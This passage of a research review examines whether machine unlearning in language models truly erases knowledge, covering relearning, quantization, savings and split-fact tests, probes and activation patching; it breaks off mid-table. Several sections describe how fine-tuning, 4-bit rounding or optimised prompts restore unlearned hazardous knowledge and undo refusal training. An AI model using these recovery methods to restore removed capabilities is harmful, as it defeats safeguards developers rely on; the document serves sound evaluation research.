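Removed knowledge can also return by accident, for example if a company fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose and undoes part of the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) in which a model had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning the model on general descriptions of the characters led it to reproduce the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it.

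The topic of the retraining text seems to have little effect on how much removed knowledge returns. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, closely related text restored more than loosely related text, but the collections differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter.

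They then tested topic and sentence structure separately. Their model, a version of Llama 2 7B Chat, had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors and had to unlearn ten of them. In the test, the model had to give each author's full name from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about full names in the same form as the test, but only for different authors.

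After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, questions about the same authors brought back none of the names. Questions of the same form but about other people brought names back after a few steps, so the model must have kept those names.

The answers shared a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Yoon and colleagues measured the model's error on each part and found that unlearning had suppressed the phrase more than the name. Training on similar questions brought the names back because it restored the phrase. This resembles the loss of task alignment that Zheng and colleagues found in ordinary fine-tuning.

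Safety training that teaches a model to refuse was even easier to undo this way. Yoon and colleagues regard such training as suppression from the start.

If uniform wording causes the problem, varied wording should reduce it. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the forget questions in different forms before unlearning. They measured the similarity of two texts as

1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer text).

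Rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forget questions and the later relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning then suppressed the phrase and the name about equally, and after 50 steps no names returned during relearning. The model also forgot in fewer steps, which reduced collateral damage. Its answers about the retained authors overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 without rewriting.

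This is a clear improvement, but the relearning questions still had the original form, and other data might bring the names back. TOFU's questions are also unusually uniform, so sentence structure may matter less when the forget set consists of varied documents.

### Rounding can undo unlearning

Developers often round a model's weights so that it needs less memory, a process called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this can restore removed knowledge without further training. With unlearning methods that also train the model to keep its other knowledge, models retained on average 21% of what they were supposed to forget before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

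Rounding replaces each weight w with the nearest of a few permitted values:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1).

Here N is the number of bits and Δ is the distance between permitted values. If the largest weight is 200, the permitted values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both numbers round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains. Unlearning usually makes small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so 4-bit rounding can give many weights the same values they would have had without unlearning.

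The researchers used the Harry Potter novels as a forget set and scored how closely the model continued passages in the original words. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered this score from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 75.6, while rounding to 8 bits left it at 12.4. To check that rounding had not simply made the model better at the test, the researchers also rounded a retrained model that had not learned the novels. It scored 14.3 before 4-bit rounding and 13.6 afterwards. Rounding to 4 bits had therefore recovered text that the unlearned model still held.

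After gradient ascent without a retain term, the model scored zero on the test both before and after rounding, an apparent pass, but it also scored zero on questions about the material it was meant to keep.

Larger changes survive rounding better, but they can do more damage to the model's other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. After 4-bit rounding, one version kept its score on the novels at about 16, but it scored 35.5 on retained material, compared with 51.3 for the rounded model without this protection. Another version's score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero.

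*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding still brought back some knowledge after every gradient-based removal method it tested. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method after which knowledge did not consistently return at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less useful.

Resistance to rounding is still far from enough to show erasure. Xu and colleagues rounded a model whose accuracy had fallen to zero after 100 removal requests with gradient ascent, and it stayed at zero. This was the same model that relearning restored to 78.2%. The repeated changes were probably too large for rounding to cancel, but the model could still recover through relearning.

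## How can recovery be told apart from learning again?

Retraining can restore old knowledge or teach it again. This made it hard to interpret the recoveries that Xu and colleagues achieved by retraining models on the forget set.

Researchers have two main ways to tell recovery from relearning, both based on ideas older than language models. They can compare how much training is needed, because a model that has kept something should need less than one that never learned the material. Or they can retrain the model on some of the lost facts and test it on others, which the retraining cannot have taught.

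### Learning faster the second time

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of syllables, let time pass and then learned them again. He measured how much less work the second learning took. This reduction is called savings:

savings = (T_first − T_again) / T_first,

where T is the number of repetitions, or for a model the number of training steps. If a list took 20 readings the first time and 12 the second, the savings are 40%. In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson reported savings even for items that people no longer recognised.

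Practice can also make learning faster in general. Someone who has memorised many lists may learn any list quickly, including one they have completely forgotten. It is therefore fairer to compare an old list with a new one of equal difficulty.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, made this comparison with a small neural network. They taught it 16 addition problems that contained a 1, such as 1 + 4, and then 16 that contained a 2. After five passes through the new problems, it answered an average of 2.8 of the 16 old ones correctly. After 40 passes, they trained it on the old problems again, mixed with unfamiliar problems that contained a 3. Over the first 25 passes of this retraining, it made significantly fewer errors on the old problems than on the unfamiliar ones.

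Accuracy on the old problems rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, which would have looked more impressive without the unfamiliar problems for comparison. Over the first five passes, the network did about equally well on the unfamiliar problems, which contained a 3, so the rapid rise did not prove memory. The network did better on the old problems only over the longer period.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also trained new networks on both sets from the start and found no significant difference in difficulty. But those networks had not learned the problems with a 2, so the check does not show whether learning those problems had made the problems with a 3 harder to learn.

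### Practising some facts can restore others

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, tested whether a network could recover material that was left out of its retraining. They trained a network on 100 pairs of random patterns to produce the second pattern in each pair when given the first. Then they trained it on five new pairs, which made its old answers less accurate. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its answers on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. Retraining on only ten pairs had a similar effect on the remaining 90.

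The pairs were random, so practising some of them gave no information about the rest. The unpractised pairs improved because each pair depends on many weights, and each weight helps to store many pairs. Retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values.

Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of this effect for a simpler network with a single layer of weights. Let c be the average overlap between the weight changes that two pairs call for, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the network practises m pairs, each practised pair benefits from its own change and from its overlap with the other m − 1. An unpractised pair benefits only from overlap, so its improvement as a share of a practised pair's is

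m · c / (1 + (m − 1) · c).

For random patterns of zeros and ones, c is about 0.25. The share is then 12.5 / 13.25, or 94%, with 50 practised pairs, and 77% with ten. These figures apply only to the very start of retraining, and the benefit to unpractised pairs shrinks as retraining continues.

Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that such recovery is more likely than not in a simple linear network that has at least as many weights as associations and forgets through random changes to its weights. A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its output for an input (x, y) is a · x + b · y. Suppose it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 0) and −0.4 for (0.6, 0.8). Only a = 2 and b = −2 give both outputs.

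Suppose that forgetting moves the weights to (3, −1). The answer to the first input becomes 3, an error of 1, and the answer to the second becomes 1 instead of −0.4. Retraining on the second input alone moves the weights to the nearest point where that answer is right, (2.16, −2.12). The answer to the first input is now 2.16, so its error has fallen from 1 to 0.16 without any retraining on that input.

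The table compares this case with two others. In each, the network trains only on the second input.

| State before retraining | Weights before | Weights after | Error on the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, then shifted | (3, −1) | (2.16, −2.12) | 1 → 0.16 |
| Learned, then halved | (1, −1) | (0.88, −1.16) | 1 → 1.12 |
| Never learned | (0, 0) | (−0.24, −0.32) | 2 → 2.24 |

Retraining can also make the first answer worse, depending on the direction of the random shift. With two weights, the chance of improvement is 68%. This chance approaches 100% in larger networks if the number of associations grows in proportion to the number of weights. On average, relearning n₂ associations in a network with n weights removes a fraction n₂/n of the error on each of the other associations. Relearning 50 associations in a network with 100 weights removes half of that error, but relearning 90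 in a network with 1,000 weights removes only 9%.

The halved network shows why a lack of recovery does not prove erasure. Doubling both weights would restore both answers exactly, yet retraining on one association makes the other worse. Stone and Jupp later proved, in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), that this happens on average whenever forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero by the same factor.

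Unrelated training can sometimes restore old associations too. In *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1995), Harvey and Stone repeated Hinton and Plaut's procedure but replaced the retraining with five more new pairs. Performance on the original 100 pairs had improved in 63% of 380 runs after one pass, but in fewer than half after the fifth. The new pairs did not contain the old answers, so even this brief recovery suggests that the network had kept some of what it had learned. But to show that practice on related facts brought the others back, an experimenter also needs to try unrelated training. Stone and Jupp proved that, in their linear network, learning a new set gives less recovery on average than relearning an old one.

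Evidence is mixed on whether relearning part of what they once learned helps people remember the rest. Stone and two colleagues had volunteers learn the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a delay to allow forgetting, relearning some positions improved memory for the others. Other studies have not found this benefit, and seeing part of a learned list can make the rest harder to recall.

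### Splitting the facts in two

Deeb and Roger turned this idea into a test for unlearning. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They made a model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model does better than guessing on that fifth, it must be using information still in the weights.

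They used four datasets:

- Years contains events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU contains exam questions, which they grouped into subjects that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped contains questions about biology and cybersecurity that could bear on weapons or attacks. Deeb and Roger removed questions that resembled one another, which left 785 of 3,260.
- Random Birthdays contains invented names with random years of birth.

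Models had learned the material in the first three datasets during pretraining, whereas Deeb and Roger had to add the birthdays by fine-tuning.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The researchers compared RMU, gradient ascent plus a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Each retraining run used 628 facts, and each test used 157 others.

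Their measure of success was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining.

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of retraining. The original model is retrained too, so the ratio accounts for any general benefit from practice with the question format. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

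On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to retain fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many retraining settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A developer who tried only one or two settings could have mistaken the model's resistance to retraining for evidence that the capability had been removed.

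To check whether the test could detect facts that were certainly present, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid them. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test therefore worked even when the model hid only some of a set of similar facts. Deeb and Roger warn that it might still fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of its network.

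### Correcting for guesses and clues

The recovery rate makes no allowance for guessing. With four choices, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% of the answers right. If the original model scores 80%, this ignorant model has a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%, although it has recovered nothing. A simple correction subtracts the guessing score from both accuracies:

corrected recovery = (unlearned − guessing) / (original − guessing).

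Suppose the unlearned model scores 70.4% after retraining and the original scores 80%. The raw recovery rate is 88%, while the corrected rate is 45.4/55, or about 83%. The correction is larger when the original model does worse. If the original scores 50% and the unlearned model scores 44%, the raw rate is again 88%, but the corrected rate is 76%. Deeb and Roger's main conclusion still holds after this correction, though 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back.

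A model that never learned the facts provides a better baseline than an assumed guessing score, because its score also reflects any clues in the retraining data. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays and trained it on four-fifths of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%. Part of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing may be luck, since they tried several learning rates and took the highest score.

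An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows why this check was necessary. They turned TOFU's facts into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of them. Its accuracy on the other questions improved significantly, even though the model is older than TOFU and could not have learned the answers. The questions must have shared patterns that made right answers easier to spot. Without a never-trained reference, the same improvement in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

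Feng and colleagues also found that data format affects how much of a lost capability returns. Relearning usually needed fewer examples when the data matched the format of the unlearning data. A failed recovery may therefore mean only that the tester chose the wrong format.

Even a prompt can supply answers. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer again. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, while getting 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions right takes about 1,430 bits. The string therefore has room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contains them. To test whether a string could pass on answers, they optimised one on a model that had memorised the test and gave it to a model that had not. The second model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A computer-optimised prompt therefore needs the same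 control as retraining, unlike a short question written by a person.

### Why the invented birthdays behaved differently

On the random birthdays, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, a never-trained reference model with 31.2% accuracy would have a recovery rate of about 31%. The rates below 35% could therefore mean that almost nothing came back, and they are the closest to erasure of any results in the study.

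Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, so later training can easily reverse it. They cite *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023), which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a small change on top of them, which the researchers call a wrapper. By the same reasoning, unlearning can remove a thin layer of fine-tuned facts but may only add another thin layer over knowledge from pretraining. However, Jain and colleagues studied procedural abilities, so their findings may not apply to isolated facts such as birthdays.

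*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, suggests another reason. Invented facts have few connections with the rest of a model's knowledge, whereas facts from pretraining may share weights with much of what the model should keep. Results from *PULSE* (2025) fit this explanation, since unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced an image-and-text model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by over 90%.

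Fine-tuned facts are not always easy to erase, though. Yoon and colleagues recovered the names of invented authors that a model had learned by fine-tuning, even after gradient ascent. Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and this small flaw reversed their result, so that retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods other than RMU.

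### The same facts with different histories

A model may relearn a fact quickly because it still has a trace of that fact. It may also be familiar with the name, the possible answers or the type of question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these explanations with 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. One fact was that the element of a being called Myrorak is zoridium. The model could have one of three histories with it:

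| History | What the training text stated |
|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and Myrorak has a certain registry code |
| Exposed but not taught | Myrorak has that registry code, and Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Taught a wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and Myrorak has that registry code |

The exposed model's training data included both "Myrorak" and "zoridium" but never linked them. The model with the wrong answer had trained on the question about Myrorak's element. Zhou rotated the facts through the histories in separate training runs, so that the same fact could be compared across histories. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts. After 100 steps of this training, Zhou gave copies of each model two statements of one old fact and tested the copies with different wording. The final analysis covered 192 facts that had not been used to choose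 the settings.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right answer, compared with the seven other possible answers to the same kind of question. Zhou used the log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and measured the gain in L after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 training updates. If p rises from 20% to 50%, for example, L rises from −1.39 to 0, a gain of 1.39. Savings here means the average gain for taught facts minus the average gain for exposed facts.

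The savings were 0.177, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19. They were positive in all three repetitions, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Facts with a wrong answer showed no such advantage over exposed facts (−0.002), so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. But the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and hidden a benefit from practice, so Zhou doesn't claim that practice has no effect.

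### When forgetting is only partial

Before relearning began, the log-odds of the taught facts were still about 0.38 to 0.43 higher than those of the exposed facts, a gap more than twice as large as the savings. Zhou tried to remove this gap by training the models harder on wrong answers. That reduced it to about 0.09, but both models fell to chance and could no longer predict ordinary training text. The gap had shrunk because the models had stopped working, so comparing their relearning would have meant little.

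Measuring gains instead of final scores subtracts each model's starting level, but that level can still affect how much the model gains. For example, a model that is already almost certain of an answer has little room to improve. When Zhou applied the measure before any forgetting, the savings were −4.89, even though the taught facts were fully available.

Zhou adjusted for the remaining advantage in two ways. The first used a regression to estimate what the savings would be if a taught fact and its exposed counterpart started at the same level. The second compared the gains of taught and exposed facts that started at similar levels. Both gave positive savings in every repetition, and the second gave 0.22 to 0.26, more than the unadjusted figure. Both adjustments account only for differences that Zhou measured, and the regression may have to extrapolate beyond the data.

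Zhou also converted the advantage into training updates. A typical fact that the model had never seen needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. Taught facts needed about 0.69 fewer updates than exposed ones, a difference equal to about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact. This difference includes the benefit of the head start, because it counts updates to a fixed target. It is also less certain than the main result, since the unseen facts were a separate set and the confidence interval in one of the three repetitions included zero.

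An 18% reduction is evidence that the model had kept something, but it does not show that the whole fact was still there, since a partial trace could also speed up learning. Deeb and Roger's split test can show more, because the model has to produce answers it did not see during retraining.

### Which controls each test needs

When researchers retrain a model on the material it has lost, they need to give the same retraining to a reference model that was never trained on that material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a reference model trained on data filtered to remove the unwanted knowledge. This model needed 350 steps to match the performance of an unfiltered model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed at most 50. By Ebbinghaus's formula, the savings were at least 86%.

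*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that the number of training steps can mean little by itself. Researchers edited a model to suppress a secret, and training directly on the secret restored it in one step. But the unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps in the same test. With numbers this small, the test could hardly distinguish a model that had kept the secret from one that was learning it for the first time. Training on background text that did not contain the secret gave the impression that it had been erased, because the edited model did not recover it in 50 steps. Neither did a model with random weights.

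A model can also relearn more slowly than the reference. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a type of handwritten digit produced fewer of those digits after relearning than the reference, a model retrained without them. With photographs of faces, however, every unlearned model recovered more than the reference. Unusually slow relearning, like the failures to relearn in Xu and colleagues' experiments, is a sign of damage or lasting disruption, not of especially thorough erasure.

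The table sets out what each test needs and what its results can establish.

| Test | Main control | What recovery can establish | Why the test may miss retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the lost material and measure speed | A never-trained reference with similar general ability | Earlier training left something that makes relearning faster | Unlearning may have damaged the ability to learn |
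| Retrain on some facts and test others | A never-trained reference retrained on the same facts | The model still held information about the tested facts | The model may hide each fact separately, or the format may be wrong |
| Train on unrelated text | A never-trained reference trained on the same text | The model kept relevant knowledge that the text did not supply | The text may not reverse the change that hides the knowledge |
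| Compare matched histories | Exposure to the same words without the fact | Learning that particular fact made it easier to relearn | The remaining trace may be too weak to measure |

These controls are easiest to provide for invented facts. Zhou's method requires control over what the model originally learned, which an outside tester of a finished model does not have. For facts that appear all over the internet, there may be no suitable comparison model that was never trained on them. Splitting the material, so that the model is retrained on one part and tested on another, avoids some of this problem, but only if the parts are independent. Deeb and Roger point out that their test cannot easily cover a skill such as programming, because practice on some programming problems helps a model solve others.

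## Can the difference be seen without retraining the model?

Some tests don't change a model's weights, which avoids the risk of teaching it the missing facts through retraining. A researcher can give the model hints, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with their students, or examine its hidden states for traces of the missing answer.

### Supplying the start of an answer

People with a name on the tip of their tongue can often recall it after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hint on 16 language models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters. When a model got a factual question wrong, they supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model finish. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the hint would be the whole answer. On three English question sets, the hint corrected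 between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

These were ordinary mistakes, not losses caused by fine-tuning. A hint also narrows the choice of answers. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without remembering it. To separate guessing from memory, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same kind of answer, such as two places. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, choosing pairs in which the model had given both tokens similar probabilities. If the hint only narrowed the choice, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. The four models they tested this way continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore held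 some information about the answers, but this preference is too weak to show that a model knows any particular fact.

Models could also reach many of the answers without a hint. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, at least one attempt was correct for 77% of the questions it had got wrong until given the hint, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses.

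In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On questions asked both with and without answer options, accuracy without options fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning, while accuracy with options hardly changed. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer, so a weakened memory might be enough to choose correctly.

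Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply. For example, the strict scoring rejected a right answer if an explanation followed it. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300 answers. The examples showed the model how to answer without giving it the answers, so most of these facts had never been lost. Reading a sample of wrong answers is an easy first check for forgetting.

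### Training a probe on the hidden states

Prompts and hints can fail even when a model is able to recover, as Xu and colleagues found. In such cases, researchers can look for the knowledge in the hidden states with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train while keeping the model itself fixed. For a hidden state h, the probe gives each class c the score

score_c = w_c · h + b_c

and chooses the class with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's own numbers, w_c and b_c. If the probe classifies new examples correctly, the hidden states contain information that separates the classes, whether or not the model's output depends on it.

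Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained an image classifier on ten groups of ten classes, one group at a time. Its accuracy on the first group fell from 54.8% to zero. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the network had evidently stopped choosing those classes. A probe on the last block of layers still reached 46.8%, down from 61.6% before the forgetting.

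They then replaced the output layer and trained the new one on the first group, with the rest of the network frozen. Accuracy rose to 41.5%. They describe this as 75.7% of the original level, but elsewhere they give the original accuracy as 63.0%, which would make the figure 66%.

These results place most of the damage near the output. They don't show that the network retained what it had learned about the first group, because both the probe and the new output layer learned those classes from labelled images. Features learned from the other 90 classes may have been enough to tell the first group's classes apart. Probes on the first two blocks did slightly better after the forgetting than before it, which suggests that they relied on general visual features rather than memories of particular classes. Trivedi and Melwani report no comparison with a network never trained on the first group.

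Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made that comparison in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They used seven methods to make an image classifier forget one of its ten classes, airplanes, and then trained a probe on each resulting network. On airplane images, the probe scored 98.2% for the original network and 45.1% for a network retrained without airplanes, so a probe can do fairly well even when the network has no memory of the class. Four of the unlearned networks almost never recognised an airplane, yet their probes scored between 70.2% and 83.4%. Those scores are 47% to 72% of the way from the retrained network's score to the original's.

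Probes can also reveal differences between models that give similar answers. In one version of their artificial-grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues penalised the network for moving away from its pretrained weights. The network stopped producing the unwanted rules as quickly as before, but the penalty could preserve the hidden states that supported those rules.

Some information did not come back. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for details finer than whole classes, such as recurring visual patterns. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. After an image classifier had trained on new tasks, many of the features it had used for old images were no longer active. The researchers then fitted a linear translation from the new hidden states to the old ones,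 choosing W and b to minimise the average of

‖W · h_new + b − h_old‖².

The translation reactivated many features and restored most of the lost accuracy. Recovery was incomplete for every training method except one, which keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's. With ordinary training, recovery declined as the number of later tasks grew. A simple nonlinear translation did not significantly improve recovery. Filus and colleagues found no feature that was completely lost, but they counted a feature as surviving even if a classifier could only barely detect it.

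### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A linear probe can miss information that a hidden state contains. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and the answer is "yes" if they have the same sign. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then mean yes, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean no. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four states correctly, even though the sign of the two numbers' product gives the right answer for all four.

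Information can also remain in scores that fall below a threshold. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Scores of −0.1 and −3 therefore produce the same output, even if the difference between them indicates whether a suppressed feature is present. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a small network, reports this kind of suppression. It found that restoring one bias, a number that shifts a score up or down, partly exposed the feature again, and that stronger probes still detected some of the remaining information. The study does not establish that large language models behave the same way.

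A probe can miss a difference between an unlearned network and a retrained one, as it did with one of Yong and colleagues' networks. After unlearning with a method called SCRUB, the probe scored 46.0% on airplanes, almost the same as for the retrained network. But by a measure of representation similarity, the unlearned network's hidden states differed from those of retrained networks much more than the retrained networks' hidden states differed from one another. This does not prove that the network remembered airplanes, since damage could have the same effect.

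A probe also covers only the hidden states that the chosen inputs produce. If those inputs never activate a fact, it may remain in the weights without being detectable in those states.

### Forecasting recovery from the middle layers

A trace of knowledge in the hidden states matters more if it predicts whether the knowledge will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces in 398 public models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. Its score, J-Access, measures how often an author's name is detectable in the middle layers when the model does not give it.

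The simplest way to turn a hidden state into words is to apply the model's output layer to it directly. Researchers call this the logit lens. It works only if the middle and final layers represent words in the same way, which unlearning may have changed. Song and colleagues instead used the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how the later layers would transform the state. For a hidden state h at layer ℓ, the result is

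z = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ · h).

Here J_ℓ is the average effect that small changes at layer ℓ have on a later layer, Norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W_U converts the result into one score for every token. The researchers asked the model about a forgotten author without giving the author's name. They counted the name as accessible if part of it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions they examined. They left out questions where the model gave the name in its answer.

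Let A be the share of the remaining questions for which the name is accessible. Then

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference),

where the reference is a model that was never trained on the authors. If the three rates are 50% for the unlearned model, 20% for the reference and 80% for the original, J-Access is 0.5. A score of 0 matches the reference and a score of 1 matches the original model.

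Of the 398 models, 85% had a higher access rate than the reference. The difference was statistically significant for 73%, after a correction for the number of tests. The median J-Access was 0.69, but it varied widely by method, from 0.00 for models unlearned with NPO to 1.00 for models that had only learned to reply "I don't know". The lens did not find the same signal for comparable authors that the models had never seen, so it was not producing names at random.

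To test whether the score predicts recovery, the researchers retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the reference the same training. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Part of this correlation may arise because some models had forgotten less and so started closer to recovery.

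The score correlated less strongly, at 0.35, with how many facts returned beyond what the reference gained from the same training. This correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how well each model had forgotten and how useful it remained. Among models unlearned by the same method it was 0.45, and it rose to 0.71 when the score also covered words from the answers. But it was only 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which are the models a developer is most likely to release.

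J-Access could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that stayed missing, it ranked the returned fact higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The model's ordinary probability for the right answer did slightly better, at 58.2%. Someone who wants a company to remove one record would therefore learn almost nothing about that record from the model's score.

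Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reopens it for others. They base this on *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study that restored individual hidden states and weights in two unlearned models to find what had blocked the answers. The stock phrase in Yoon and colleagues' experiment would be one such route.

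### Copying hidden states between models

A lens or a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Activation patching tests whether the information is used by copying a hidden state from one model run into another and measuring how the output changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this method to compare an original model, an unlearned model and a never-trained reference as they process the same question and answer.

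The researchers first copy the reference's hidden state at one layer into the original model. They record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls, and call this fall Δ_ref. A large fall means that the original model's state at that layer held information that the reference lacks. They then do the same with the unlearned model's state, which gives Δ_unl. The erasure at that layer is

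r = Δ_unl / Δ_ref,

limited to values between 0 and 1. The depth score is an average over layers that gives more weight to those where the reference's state made more difference:

depth = Σ(Δ_ref · r) / Σ Δ_ref.

The score excludes layers where Δ_ref is 0.05 or less. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that the unlearned model's states are no more useful than the reference's.

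One question in the data had the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference's state lowered the log-probability of that answer by 1.299. The state from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" lowered it by only 0.299, so the ratio r was 0.23. Over the layers included in the score, the depth score was 0.209. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would suggest that most of the fact was gone. Unlearning had changed the hidden states so that the output layer could not decode them directly, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

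Lee and colleagues tested the score on models whose training history they knew. Models trained without 10% of the forget set scored about 0.15, and those trained without 50% scored about 0.50. They also tested 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 65% for a measure of representation similarity. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the groups.

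By this measure, teaching a model to say "I don't know" left most facts intact. One such model had an average depth of 0.076, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and 0.025 on people's names. Training may have reached deeper layers on yes-or-no questions because "I don't know" partly contradicts the answer.

*TULIP* (2026) raises an objection to activation patching in general. If the model that receives a hidden state already knows the fact, its later layers may supply the answer themselves. The comparison with the reference's states partly deals with this, because the same original model receives both. Even so, a low depth score shows only that the original model can use the state, and the unlearned model may be unable to. *TULIP* also tested a receiving model that had never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, which varied between inputs, this model could turn the copied state into the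 answer just as well, so the fact must have come from that state.

The depth score also needs a reference model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten, which developers often don't have. Without one, Lee and colleagues could still rank 150 unlearned models in nearly the same order, but they couldn't tell how close each came to full erasure. Because the score is capped at 1, a badly damaged model can look perfectly unlearned. Lee and colleagues tested the score only on short answers about the fictional writers in TOFU.

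Song and colleagues provide evidence that depth matters for recovery. They chose models with high and low depth scores and retrained them on facts about some of the forgotten authors. The last column gives the share of facts about other authors that returned.

| Unlearning method | Depth score | Facts that returned |
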